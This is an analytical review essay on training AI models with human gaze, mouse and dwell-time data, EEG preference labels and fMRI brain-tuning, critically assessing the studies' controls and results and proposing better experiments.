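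With pictures, the effect is reversed. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) showed 30 people 60 pairs of AI-generated images each, side by side. The participants looked at the image they chose for an average of 2.30 seconds and at the other for 2.13. A classifier tested on new people predicted the choice with 68% accuracy without using the last place they looked. The last place alone gave 76%, but that look came just before the person pressed a key, which revealed the choice anyway.

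Gaze may be more useful for estimating how confident people were in their choices. Less confident participants switched between the two images more often. The number of switches distinguished high-confidence choices from the rest with 66% accuracy, compared with 58% for response time and 55% for always guessing the more common category. Developers could use the number of switches to give uncertain labels less weight, as Donoso suggests doing with brain signals.

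Few studies have trained language models on recorded gaze. In *The Pupil Becomes the Master*, Kiegeland and colleagues (2024) used eye-tracking feedback in DPO to control whether generated text had positive or negative sentiment. They concluded that this feedback could be a valuable signal, but the sentiment of a text doesn't determine whether a reader likes it.

Bondar and colleagues trained Mistral 7B to recognize grammatical sentences, using 153 pairs of correct and incorrect sentences and the eye movements of 38 readers. They added a term to the DPO loss that pushes the model to represent the two sentences in a pair differently, and more strongly when readers' eye movements differed more between the two sentences. On sentences unlike the training data, the original model scored 72.9%, the model trained with ordinary DPO scored 67.2%, and the model trained with DPO and gaze scored 79.3%.

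When the team kept the push but removed the gaze data, accuracy was 73.7%, so about half of the advantage over ordinary DPO came from the push. The other half may come from gaze, but removing the gaze data also changed how strong the push was. Swapping eye movements between sentence pairs would be a better control, because it would keep the range of push strengths while breaking the link between each pair and its own gaze data. Adding computer-generated eye movements for 30 more pairs changed accuracy by less than half a point.

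### Webcams, mouse movements and time on screen

Chatbot companies can't give every user an eye tracker, but they can log mouse movements and scrolling. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tested whether mouse data and gaze estimated from webcams could help predict which answers people prefer. The 59 online workers in the study asked chatbots about topics they chose and, in some tasks, compared two answers side by side. Reward models that used only the text predicted their preferences with about 55% accuracy. A model that also used gaze and mouse data reached 64%. Accuracy was 63% when the model used text and mouse data without gaze, and 61% when it used text and gaze without mouse data.

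These figures are probably too high, because the team chose the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the test data. Accuracy was 61% when the team used every measurement. Some measurements also covered the time when workers were entering their verdicts, so the mouse data may have recorded them clicking their answer.

The team then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models with DPO, and had another AI model rate their answers from 1 to 10. Training raised the average rating by 0.12 with the text-only reward model and by 0.35 with the one that added mouse data. Adding gaze data as well reduced the gain to 0.19, perhaps because webcam gaze is noisy. Training on the workers' own clicks raised the rating by only 0.11, but that isn't a fair comparison because the team used a different version of DPO for the clicks, which couldn't account for how confident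 each label was.

This reward model also needs someone to read every answer it scores. GazeReward can score the thousands of new answers a language model writes during RLHF, but only because it uses predicted gaze, which doesn't reflect any real person's reaction to the answer. Chang and colleagues also warn that their findings could encourage companies to track people's mouse or eye movements without consent.

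Dwell time, the time an answer stays on the screen, is even easier to collect. Most apps can log it with little effort, while only 1% to 3% of users rate answers, according to research that Chang and colleagues cite. Recommender systems have long used this kind of signal. In 2012 YouTube began favoring videos that people watched for longer over those that got more clicks, partly to stop rewarding misleading titles. It later added surveys of viewer satisfaction, because people don't always value what holds their attention.

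The simplest way for a chatbot to increase dwell time is to write more. At 240 words per minute, a 120-word answer takes 30 seconds to read and a 360-word answer takes 90, even if the extra words are padding. A reward based on total dwell time would therefore favor longer answers, and a one-sentence answer that gave the user what she needed would score poorly. Training on reading behavior doesn't always lengthen answers, however. In Chang's experiment, the models trained with mouse data wrote answers about 11% shorter than before DPO.

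Dividing dwell time by the number of words would remove the reward for padding but favor text that is hard to read. In OASST-ETC, it would have tended to favor the rejected answers. A developer could instead follow YouTube's example and ask a small sample of users whether the answer solved their problem, then train a model to predict their replies from dwell time, answer length and the type of question. That model might score a quick exit as a good sign for an answer about cooking times and a bad sign for a long explanation of a contract.

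## Turning EEG into preference labels for language models

*Cognitive Feedback* (November 2025) covers every step from recording EEG to training a language model. Harada and Oseki wanted preference labels that required no more effort from annotators than reading. Labels from another AI model require even less human effort, but Harada and Oseki cite studies in which people disagreed with AI judgments up to 46% of the time, and they point out that someone must first align the judging model.

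### From film reviews to training pairs

The recordings came from ZuCo, a dataset used in many EEG-to-text studies. *ZuCo, a simultaneous EEG and eye-tracking resource for natural sentence reading* (Hollenstein, Rotsztejn and colleagues, 2018) describes recordings of 12 people reading 400 sentences from film reviews at their own pace. The sentences came from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, where they were already labeled as positive, neutral or negative.

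Harada and Oseki turned this material into training data in four steps:

1. They paired positive sentences with neutral and negative ones, and marked the positive sentence in each pair as preferred.
2. They described each word with its text embedding and with 840 numbers summarizing the EEG from the time the reader's eyes were on it. A version of Llama 3 8B, changed to output a score instead of text, learned from these to score the positive sentence higher.
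3. They split the sentences into ten groups, trained the decoder on nine and had it score the tenth, until it had scored all 400. This produced 3,640 labeled pairs.
4. They used those labels for DPO on GPT-2-large, a small and old language model, to make it write more positive film reviews.

The table shows how often the decoder scored the positive sentence higher.

| Decoder's input | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
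|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 79.3% ± 0.6 | 79.1% ± 0.9 |
| Text and EEG | 82.9% ± 1.1 | 81.6% ± 0.5 |
| Text and random noise | 75.4% ± 2.8 | 77.4% ± 2.3 |

### Comparing brain, human and AI labels

ZuCo's readers had also rated 47 of the sentences on a five-point scale, which gave Harada and Oseki human labels for 506 pairs. They trained one language model on those labels, one on the EEG decoder's labels for the same pairs, and one on the text-only decoder's labels, which they call AI feedback. GPT-4o then compared the models' outputs and picked the more positive review. The model trained on EEG labels did about as well as the other two, or slightly better, and wrote more positive text than GPT-2-large had before this training.

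This result is weaker than it sounds, because the three sets of labels were probably much alike. If the accuracies in the table hold for these 506 pairs, adding EEG corrected a net 18 labels. The readers' own ratings matched the treebank's labels 79.5% of the time on average, and 54% for the least accurate reader. Three models trained toward the same goal on labels with similar error rates should perform about the same.

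The human ratings were also at a disadvantage because the decoder had trained on the treebank's labels and the final test measured positivity as the treebank defines it, while the readers had only their own opinion of each film.

The experiment also didn't save any labeling. The decoder needed the correct labels for 360 sentences before it could label the other 40. Harada and Oseki intend the decoder to train on a small labeled set and then label a much larger one, but they haven't tested it at that ratio. A developer who trusts GPT-4o to judge which of two reviews is more positive could have asked it to label the 506 pairs directly.

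### Sentiment in place of preference

The labels describe the sentences, not the readers' preferences. A reader may enjoy a witty attack on a bad film more than a dull compliment to a good one, but the pairs always label the compliment as preferred. The human ratings don't measure preference between texts either. People rated how good the film seemed from the sentence, so someone who loved the witty attack would still have given the film a 1.

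Each test group had 14 positive sentences and 26 others, which makes 364 possible pairs, or 3,640 across the ten groups. That is one label per pair, not one for each of the 12 readers, so the training data can't reflect individual taste, even if two readers had opposite reactions to a review.

One prompt was the opening of a negative review, which asked whether we really need a 77-minute film to tell us something. Before training, GPT-2-large continued it in a negative tone. After training, the model answered "Absolutely!" and praised the players of a great team. The second continuation is more positive, as intended, but few people looking for an honest review would prefer it.

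Sentiment is a reasonable task to start with, and the original DPO paper also used it. It has a known answer, so researchers can count the decoder's mistakes. For the same reason, success on it is little evidence that the decoder would work for preferences that have no known answer.

### How much the EEG contributed

Text and EEG together scored about 33 points above the 50% expected from guessing, and text alone scored about 29 points above it. A developer always has the text, so the recording adds 3.6 points.

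Those 3.6 points correspond to about 131 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent. Each positive sentence appears in 26 of them, so better scores for as few as six sentences could produce the whole gain. The paper reports the improvement as statistically significant, but a more convincing test would resample whole sentences to show whether the gain would persist with a different set of reviews.

The decoder scored 7.5 points higher with EEG than with noise, but more than half of that gap arose because noise lowered its score below what it achieved with text alone. Shuffled EEG from the same readers would have been a better control.

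Eye movements could explain part of what remains. Harada and Oseki divided the EEG into segments based on how long the reader looked at each word. Skipped words have no segment, so the gaps can reveal which words they were. This method may also have made the decoder less accurate. The brain's response to a word's meaning can peak around 0.4 seconds after the word appears, and by then the eyes have often moved on. Some of the response to "terrible" may therefore be assigned to the next word.

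An earlier experiment on the same recordings gives some evidence against the eye-movement explanation. Harada and Oseki (2024), in *認知フィードバック* ("cognitive feedback" in Japanese), trained small decoders without any text. Accuracy was 70.4% with EEG, 54.5% with gaze and 62.8% with both. If reading times or word counts predicted the answer, the gaze decoder should have done better. But adding gaze to EEG lowered accuracy, which probably indicates overfitting, so the poor result with gaze doesn't prove that gaze contains nothing useful.

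*Decoding EEG Brain Activity for Multi-Modal Natural Language Processing* (Hollenstein, Renggli and colleagues, 2021) had already combined text and EEG to classify these same film reviews. It also tested text with eye tracking and text with noise. EEG improved sentiment classification and beat several of the alternatives. It looked most promising when training data was limited, which fits the later result, since 360 sentences are very few for learning sentiment. This also suggests that the benefit might shrink or vanish against a text-only model trained on thousands of labeled reviews, which any real developer would have.

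There is fairly good evidence that these recordings contain some information about the sentences, and the best of it comes from decoders that never saw the text. *Cognitive Preference Optimization* (Harada and Oseki, March 2025 version) used a small decoder to label the pairs from EEG alone, and DPO on those labels made a language model more positive. When this model was compared directly with one trained on the readers' ratings, neither did better. Labels from EEG can evidently steer a language model, even when many of them are wrong. But every decoder was tested on sentences from the same experiment, and the studies don't report results for a reader whose recordings were left out of training.

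### Recording people while they compare answers

*VLFEEDBACK-EEG*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, fixes the most serious problem with the film reviews by recording people while they formed a preference. Its 21 participants compared pairs of answers, which also had preference labels from an AI model. The EEG contained information about preferences and matched the human labels better than the AI labels.

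That is encouraging, because a decoder that had only picked up obvious qualities of the answers might be expected to match both sets of labels about equally well. But the decoder could instead be detecting signals of movement, since people about to report a verdict also prepare to move a hand or look toward the answer they have chosen. Those signals would match a person's own verdict better than an AI model's, even if they revealed nothing about why the person preferred that answer.

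Real EEG consistently beat noise here too. But combining it with reward models already trained on other preference data did no better than using those models alone. This comparison matters most to a developer, who can run a reward model on any pair of answers without recording anyone.

The failure doesn't prove that the EEG was redundant. When two sources produce only yes-or-no outputs and their errors are independent, combining them can't be more accurate than using the better one alone, because it's best to follow the more accurate source whenever they disagree. A weaker source helps only if the system can identify which of the stronger source's outputs are uncertain.

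Suppose a reward model is confident about 70% of pairs and right on 85% of those, but right on only 55% of the rest, for an overall accuracy of 76%. Using an EEG decoder that is right 60% of the time on the uncertain pairs would raise accuracy to 77.5%. A study would need about 5,000 judgments for an 80% chance of detecting a gain that small. The team describes its own attempt as exploratory and has released the data so that others can try better ways of combining the EEG decoder with the reward model.

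### An experiment that would settle the matter

To find out whether EEG adds anything about a person's preference, researchers need pairs of answers that people disagree about. Chang and colleagues collected nearly suitable pairs in a study of online workers' gaze and mouse data. The workers asked current chatbots about topics they didn't know well, and the answers rarely contained obvious errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly predicted which answer a worker would prefer in only 53% of 695 pairs, and the text-only reward models did little better. But the workers asked their own questions, so researchers can't use the data to compare different people's reactions to the same two answers.

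A better experiment would first use an online survey to find pairs of answers that split opinion evenly, then record 40 people reading all of them. If 20 of the 40 prefer answer A, a reward model that sees only the text must predict the same preference for everyone, so it can only be right for half of them. A decoder that is right 55% of the time on such pairs must be using information about the reader. Twenty pairs and 40 readers make 800 judgments, which would give about an 80% chance of detecting 55% accuracy if the judgments were independent. Because one person's recordings share errors, the judgments wouldn't be independent, and researchers should plan for several times as many.

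The text-only model should also get each reader's earlier clicks, including any used to calibrate the EEG decoder for that reader. If a reader chose the shorter answer in 15 of her last 20 comparisons, a model could use that history to predict her next choice without EEG. Studies should therefore test whether EEG improves on a strong reward model that has both the text and this history.

The team would train the decoder on some readers and pairs and test it on others. The team should report accuracy before and after calibrating the decoder to each new person, because fine-tuning on a little of that person's data can raise a decoder's score, as Santaniello and colleagues found with fNIRS.

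Readers shouldn't know which key stands for which answer until they have finished reading. Otherwise the EEG may pick up their preparation to press the left or right key. The team would also compare the decoder with one that uses only eye movements, muscle activity and reading times, and with a version retrained on EEG shuffled between trials from the same reader and session. If the decoder trained on real EEG beats both on people and pairs that were not in its training data, and also beats the reward model that has access to past clicks, the EEG contains information missing from the other sources.

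Running DPO would make sense only after that. The team could train one language model on labels from text and clicks and another on labels that also use EEG, spending the same amount on each. New people should judge the results, because an AI judge can miss a decline that people notice. In a small check on 30 prompts, Chang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini and human raters score a model before and after DPO on labels from a text-only reward model. The AI judge's average score rose by 0.47 points on a ten-point scale, while the human raters' average fell by 0.41.

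## Fine-tuning models to predict brain activity

Brain-tuning adjusts a model so that its internal activity predicts brain recordings better. Unlike the methods described so far, it doesn't need recordings that reveal a person's judgment, such as which answer they prefer or whether a robot made a mistake. People only have to listen to a story, read a text or look at pictures.

### The loss and the score

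Suppose a volunteer hears a story in an fMRI scanner that takes an image of her brain every two seconds. Developers pair each image with the ten seconds of audio leading up to it, because blood oxygen responds late. They give the audio to a speech model, average the model's internal activity over the clip, and add a new layer that converts the average into a predicted brain image. Each image consists of tens of thousands of voxels, small cubes of tissue with one measurement each. Training lowers the squared error between the prediction and the recording:

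$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, W) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} \big\lVert R_b - W\,\bar{h}_\theta(s_b)\big\rVert^2$$

Here $s_b$ is an audio clip from the batch $B$, $\bar{h}_\theta(s_b)$ is the model's averaged activity, $W$ is the new layer and $R_b$ is the recorded image. Brain-tuning changes both $W$ and the model's parameters $\theta$. If developers instead keep $\theta$ fixed and fit only $W$, the accuracy of the predictions on new material measures the model's brain predictivity.

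Researchers usually calculate this accuracy for each voxel, as the correlation between the predicted and recorded signals during a story not used in training. Even a perfect model would score below 1, since part of every recording is noise. To estimate the noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach, researchers can play one story to the same person several times and measure how much of the signal repeats. If 49% of the variation in a voxel's signal repeats, a perfect model's predictions would correlate at $\sqrt{0.49} = 0.7$ with any one recording. A model with a correlation of 0.21 therefore reaches 30% of the ceiling. In a noisier voxel with a ceiling of 0.3, the same correlation would be 70% of the ceiling.

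Scores from different papers may not be comparable. *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (Moussa, Klakow and Toneva, 2024) describes its ceiling as the share of variation that a model could explain, and divides the correlation by that share. This would turn the 30% above into 43%. Dividing by the share doesn't change relative gains within a voxel, because the same ceiling applies before and after tuning. A 30% gain would raise a score from 0.30 to 0.39, and the share of repeatable variation that the model predicts from 9% to about 15%.

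### Vision models and robustness

Early work on vision used brain data more loosely. The 2018 study by Fong and colleagues, first released as *Using Human Brain Activity to Guide Machine Learning* (2017), used fMRI recordings to weight training images, without matching the model's internal activity to the recordings. The classifier's penalty for getting an image wrong depended on how the viewer's brain had responded to that image. Images without scans could stay in the training set at the ordinary penalty.

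Later teams wanted to make vision models more robust. Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can make a model misclassify it, and researchers hoped that a model with more brain-like internal activity would be harder to fool. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, a different group from Li's EEG critics, recorded thousands of neurons in the visual cortex of mice looking at 5,100 photographs. They then trained an image classifier with an added term:

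$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha\left[\operatorname{arctanh} S^{\text{model}}_{ij} - \operatorname{arctanh} S^{\text{mouse}}_{ij}\right]^2$$

$S^{\text{mouse}}_{ij}$ measures how similarly the mouse neurons responded to images $i$ and $j$, and $S^{\text{model}}_{ij}$ does the same for the model's internal activity. The arctanh function stretches the scale near 1 and −1, so differences there count for more. The team used similarities rather than a prediction layer because such a layer can compensate for many differences between the model and the brain, so the model itself would not have to change.

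On the noisiest test images, the classifier trained with mouse data was right about 50% of the time, compared with about 20% for an ordinary one. The table shows how much an attacker had to change a typical image to fool each model, measured by the pixel that changed most.

| Training | Smallest change that fooled the model |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0025 |
| With similarities from another vision model | 0.0028 |
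| With shuffled mouse similarities | 0.0030 |
| With mouse similarities | 0.0034 |
| On attacked images, without mouse data | 0.029 |

Shuffled similarities, which contain no real information about how mice see the images, produced more than half of the gain. Adversarial training, which uses attacked images, gave more than eight times the protection, though Li and colleagues point out that it protects less well against kinds of attack it wasn't designed for. The mouse similarities came from a model trained to predict the neurons' responses, and using the raw recordings instead didn't give the classifier the same improvement on noisy images.

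*Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid, 2024) confirmed the gain in robustness but found that it did not require mouse data. The similarities in the mouse data closely tracked how similar the images were pixel by pixel, with a correlation of 0.83. Attias and colleagues replaced the mouse data with a simple rule that marked two images as alike if their pixel similarity was above 0.8, as opposites if it was below −0.8, and as unrelated otherwise. This gave about the same robustness as the mouse data, and both versions failed against the same type of attack.

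Pixels may be a poorer substitute for recordings from higher visual areas, which respond to objects more than to edges. In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023) report that training a model with recordings from one such area in monkeys made it more robust and brought its object recognition behavior closer to people's.

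Conversely, making networks more robust seems to do little to make them more like brains. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks with monkey visual cortex and found them no more similar to it than ordinary networks were. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about how people categorize images. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) suggests that adversarially trained networks are already as robust as the biological neurons they imitate, so brain data may add little further robustness.

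### Speech models and the text-model baseline

Speech models can predict activity in the brain's language regions, but earlier work had found that they rely mostly on the sounds of words to do so. Moussa and colleagues wanted to make the models more sensitive to meaning. They brain-tuned three small models (Wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and part of Whisper) on scans of eight people who had each listened to 6.4 hours of podcast stories, and trained a separate copy of each model for each person.

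Fine-tuning improved predictions of activity in the brain's language regions by 30% for Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, but not significantly for Whisper. In all three models, these predictions came to depend less on simple sound features. The tuned models also did better on five of six other tasks, including matching a spoken request to one of 46 actions, such as setting an alarm. The exception was recognizing emotions, which depends heavily on tone of voice.

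The team ran several good controls. Pairing the audio with scans from the wrong parts of the stories made the models worse, and further training on the story audio alone changed little. The team also replaced the scans with the internal activity of Llama 2, a text model. This helped slightly more than brain-tuning on the two tasks where brain-tuning had helped Wav2vec 2.0 most.

Those two tasks were identifying which speech sounds occur in a clip and which of three types of test sentence it contains. They look more like tests of hearing than of understanding. Moussa and colleagues count them as evidence about meaning partly because training on text models improved performance on them. But a text model also carries information about spelling, which is a good guide to sound. The benefit of brain-tuning also shrank as the speech models got larger, so the same amount of data may help today's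 much larger models less.

In *BrainWavLM* (February 2025), Vattikonda, Vaidya and colleagues reported a similar result for another speech model, using 18 to 20 hours of recordings from each of three people. To avoid overfitting, they froze the original model and trained 166,000 added parameters along with the prediction layer, a method called low-rank adaptation. Tuning on brain recordings raised brain predictivity by 12.5% on average across the cortex, compared with 11.1% for tuning on the text model LLaMA instead. A model tuned on one person's scans also predicted the other two people's scans at least 7% better than the original model did. Models tuned on brain recordings and models tuned on LLaMA scored the same on a test of how well they represented word meanings.

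Tuning on the whole brain made predictions for the early auditory cortex worse, apparently because that region has too few voxels to have much effect on the tuning. The whole auditory cortex had 1,300 to 2,700 voxels per person, out of more than 80,000. Tuning on the auditory cortex alone improved predictions there. A developer who wanted a model to learn from the ventral striatum, which is also small, would have to give its voxels extra weight or leave out most of the brain.

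In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (October 2025), Moussa and Toneva fine-tuned one speech model on brain scans from three people, about 16 hours each. They mapped the scans onto a common model of the cortex and used one prediction layer for all three people. After training, they fitted new prediction layers for five other people. The tuned model needed about a fifth of a new person's recordings to match the original model's best score. With all the recordings, its brain-prediction scores were up to 50% higher than the original's. Tuning also improved predictions for 16 people in a separate dataset who had heard a different story.

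The fivefold saving applies only to the new person, after the model has trained on about 48 hours of other people's scans. It makes it easier to measure how well the model predicts her brain activity, but not to find out what she prefers. The shared layer also gives the same prediction for everyone who hears the same clip. If a voxel's response is 1 in one listener and 3 in another, predicting 2 minimizes the squared error, so the model learns the average response. That suits research on how people understand language, but it treats differences between listeners as noise.

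Besides brain prediction, Moussa and Toneva tested only the two tasks that had improved most before. Performance on these rose with more brain data until it matched that of a speech model trained on Llama 2. But the brain-tuned model predicted brain activity better, which suggests that the scans contain some information that Llama 2 lacks, even if that information didn't help with these tasks.

Two other results make it more likely that brain-tuning captures something about how the brain processes speech. In *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) found that the middle layers of ordinary speech models predict language regions best, but after tuning the last layers do. This fits the idea that the brain works from sound toward meaning. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026)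 found that tuning on fMRI also helps predict recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface, which shouldn't happen if the model had learned only the quirks of fMRI.

### Training models to predict brains badly

If predicting brain activity helps a model handle language, making it worse at that prediction should also make it worse at language. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (Merlin and Toneva, 2026) tested this on three text models: BERT, GPT-2 and a small version of Llama 3.2. The brain scans came from eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six people reading 11 stories from the Moth Radio Hour, a storytelling podcast.

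Their method, gradient reversal, sets two parts of the system against each other. A prediction layer learns to predict the scans from the model's internal activity, while the model learns to make that impossible without getting worse at predicting text. In simplified form, each training step changes the model's parameters by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\big(0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} - 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{brain}}\big)$$

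where $\eta$ is the step size, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the usual loss for predicting words and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{brain}}$ is the prediction layer's loss. The minus sign before $\mathcal{L}_{\text{brain}}$ is the reversal. The team based this loss on the squared correlation between predictions and scans, so the model couldn't succeed by making every prediction the opposite of the truth, which would still reveal the brain's response.

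The team called the resulting models "brain-misaligned", meaning only that they predict brain activity badly. Control models went through the same procedure with the scans in shuffled order. The team then ran more than 200 language tests, such as checking whether a verb agrees with its subject. For each test, they trained a small classifier on each model's internal activity and counted a win when one model did significantly better than the other. They also made brain-tuned versions by removing the reversal.

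| Model and text | People for whom brain predictivity fell | Brain-misaligned model against control | Brain-tuned model against original |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, *Harry Potter* | 7 of 8 | Worse (p < 0.001) | No significant overall difference |
| BERT, Moth | 6 of 6 | Worse (p < 0.01) | Better (p < 0.05) |
| GPT-2, *Harry Potter* | 7 of 8 | Worse, not significantly (p = 0.055) | No significant overall difference |
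| GPT-2, Moth | 3 of 6 | Inconsistent | Better (p < 0.001) |
| Llama, *Harry Potter* | 7 of 8 | Worse (p < 0.001) | Better (p < 0.001) |
| Llama, Moth | Given as 8, of 6 | Worse (p < 0.001) | Better (p < 0.01) |

The impossible figure in the last row is presumably a mistake in a caption. Overall, the brain-misaligned models did significantly worse than the controls. The losses were most noticeable in grammar and meaning, but no single area of language showed a significant loss when the team averaged over all six combinations. Win counts also don't measure how large a typical loss was.

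Merlin and Toneva included a participant only if the model had become significantly worse at predicting that person's scans without a significant change in how well it predicted text. For BERT and *Harry Potter*, six of the eight participants qualified. The rule is reasonable, because a model that still predicts brain activity can't show the effect of losing that ability. But the result then applies only to people for whom the procedure worked. The absence of a significant change also doesn't prove that the models predicted text equally well, especially since the *Harry Potter* chapter has only about 5,000 words.

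The brain-tuned models beat the controls in all six combinations, but the controls had both shuffled scans and gradient reversal, and the reversal might have damaged them. Comparing the brain-tuned models with the originals avoids that problem, but the originals had no extra training on the stories. A model tuned on correctly ordered text and shuffled scans, without the reversal, would be a better control for both problems.

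### What gradient reversal removes

Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain predictivity is necessary for a model to stay good at language. But language regions respond to language, so a model may have to discard linguistic information to stop predicting them. Suppose a scan is

$$R = Az + \varepsilon$$

where $z$ describes the text (its word meanings, grammar and so on), $A$ gives the brain's response to each feature, and $\varepsilon$ is activity unrelated to the text. A text model can predict only the $Az$ part. To make $R$ unpredictable, training has to remove the features that contribute to $Az$, and tests that depend on those features will suffer. For example, if a region responds more strongly to complicated sentences, the model can hide that response by no longer representing how complicated a sentence is.

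The same would happen with any target that depends on $z$, even if no brain was involved. The control with shuffled scans can't rule this out. Those scans have no consistent relationship to the text they accompany, so the control models had little linguistic information to lose. The control does show that the reversal procedure alone doesn't explain the damage.

Researchers could test this by replacing the scans with another language model's internal activity, with enough noise added to make it as hard to predict as a real scan. If reversal on these artificial scans did as much harm, the original result would show only that removing linguistic information damages language skills. They could also subtract from the real scans everything that the other language model can predict, and run the reversal on what remains. If this still harmed the model's language skills, it would suggest that the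 brain contains useful information about language that text models don't have.

The experiment shows that language regions of the brain respond to some of the same information that language tests require. A model could instead have predicted brain activity from features that don't help with these tests, such as word length.

### From better language to better values

Merlin and Toneva mention that other researchers, including Mineault and colleagues, expect models that resemble the brain to be safer and more trustworthy. Merlin and Toneva didn't test this, and neither did the speech studies. A model that represents language better could become better at writing either fraudulent emails or warnings about them, because both require understanding what the reader will believe. Scans of people enjoying podcast stories don't indicate which of these the model should write.

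Training that changes how a model treats people has no consistent effect on brain predictivity. In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite one team that found higher brain predictivity in models trained to follow instructions and another that found no advantage over the original models. In their own experiments, they made models specialize in areas such as social or numerical thinking, sometimes just by adding an instruction to the prompt. Specialized models tended to become relatively better at predicting the matching brain regions, but their average score across the brain hardly changed. A developer who looked only at that average could miss a substantial change in the model, including one that mattered for safety.

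To test whether brain-tuning affects a model's values, researchers would need to measure its behavior. They could brain-tune one copy of a chatbot and train another on a text model's internal activity until both did equally well on language tests. They could then compare how often each copy lies, helps with harmful requests or gives advice that people regret following. If the brain-tuned copy behaved better, improved language skills couldn't explain the difference. Recordings of people making moral judgments might suit this experiment better than recordings of people following a story.

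## Using brain data to improve moral judgement and reasoning

In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) trained language models on brain scans of people making moral judgments to test whether the scans would help the models tell right from wrong. The team called the attempt inconclusive in a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers.

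### Scans of people judging right and wrong

The scans came from a 2013 study by Koster-Hale and colleagues. People in an fMRI scanner read short stories about neutral acts and moral violations, some deliberate and some accidental, and rated each act from 1 to 4. Karpov's team used a version of the data that reduces each brain image to 1,024 numbers, one per region.

They fine-tuned four models of the BERT family, the largest with nearly 900 million parameters. An added layer learned to predict the 1,024 numbers from the model's internal activity as it processed a story. Another layer learned to answer questions from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgments, using the part that asks whether an action is wrong by common-sense standards. The table shows average accuracy on the ordinary test questions, with the best run in brackets. Guessing scores 50%.

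| Model | ETHICS only | ETHICS and scans |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 58.3% (71.7%) | 57.0% (73.7%) |
| BERT-large | 59.2% (79.3%) | 62.0% (85.4%) |
| RoBERTa-large | 79.0% (91.8%) | 80.6% (91.4%) |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 64.1% (92.3%) | 52.9% (70.0%) |

Training on brain scans gave no consistent benefit. In the LessWrong post *Inducing human-like biases in moral reasoning LMs*, RoBERTa averaged seven points lower with scans than without. In the paper, it averaged 1.6 points higher, but the number of runs with scans had fallen from 13 to four. Runs of the same model scored from about 50% to over 90%, so the averages are unreliable and depend heavily on how many runs failed to learn anything.

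The training also failed to make the models better at predicting brain activity, which was its immediate goal. The average correlation between predicted and recorded activity fell from 0.217 to 0.213 for BERT-large and from 0.173 to 0.156 for RoBERTa, and rose from 0.271 to 0.273 for DeBERTa. The models predicted activity in regions linked to moral reasoning no better than in visual regions, which the team had included as a control. Fine-tuning BERT on brain data can work, however. In *Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models*, Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe (2019) used it to improve the model's predictions of brain activity in people who were simply reading.

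Karpov and colleagues therefore never had a model that was better at predicting the brain activity of people making moral judgments, so they couldn't test whether such a model would make better moral judgments. They don't consider their result strong evidence against using brain data for alignment, but say it made them think the task is harder. They want larger datasets and suggest training on the most relevant brain regions instead of all 1,024.

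### What a higher score would have meant

Even a clear improvement would have been hard to interpret, because the scans record how people make moral judgements, whether or not those judgements are good. A model might learn from them to treat deliberate harm as worse than an accident, which most people would welcome. But the stories also included violations of purity, acts that people find disgusting or degrading even if nobody gets hurt. Even if a scan showed that a reader was disgusted, it wouldn't establish whether disgust is a good reason to condemn the act.

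The ETHICS benchmark can't settle this either, because its answers also come from people. A model that picked up a prejudice shared by the scanned participants and the benchmark's annotators would score higher. A model could also correctly label a fraud as wrong and then help a user commit it.

The team wanted to show that the scans added something beyond the participants' own 1-to-4 ratings, but they never ran the experiment with the ratings for comparison. Without that comparison, a higher score could have come from information already in the ratings, or from extra practice on moral stories.

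Written explanations may be a cheaper way than brain data to teach a model what makes an act wrong. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on moral judgments in text. Adding information about the moral foundations involved (broad concerns such as harm, fairness or loyalty) improved Mistral's performance in every setting tested.

### Training on people's choices

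Psychology experiments provide far more data on behavior than on brain activity. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) fine-tuned 14 language models on 10.7 million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The models learned to predict each participant's next choice in tasks such as gambling, memory tests and sorting objects into categories.

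All 14 models predicted new participants' choices in these experiments better than the best model without this training. But the training's effect on ETHICS was inconsistent. Of the eight models that Oh and Gobet tested on it, four improved significantly on average, one got significantly worse and three showed no significant change. On the common-sense questions that Karpov's team had used, the changes ranged from a loss of three points to a gain of seven.

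The largest average gain, 13 points, came almost entirely from the smallest of the eight models, which improved by 56 points on questions about virtues. A jump this large may only mean that the model's default answer changed. Oh and Gobet decline to interpret the ETHICS results because gains and losses followed no pattern across models or types of question. Six of the eight models also scored significantly lower on a test of school mathematics, by up to 25 points.

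Few of these experiments involved morality, so they aren't a fair test of whether moral behavior is better training data than moral brain activity. They do show that fine-tuning on largely unrelated human data can move an ETHICS score by several points. A similar gain from brain scans would mean little unless it disappeared when researchers shuffled the scans.

### Steering a model with a solver's brain activity

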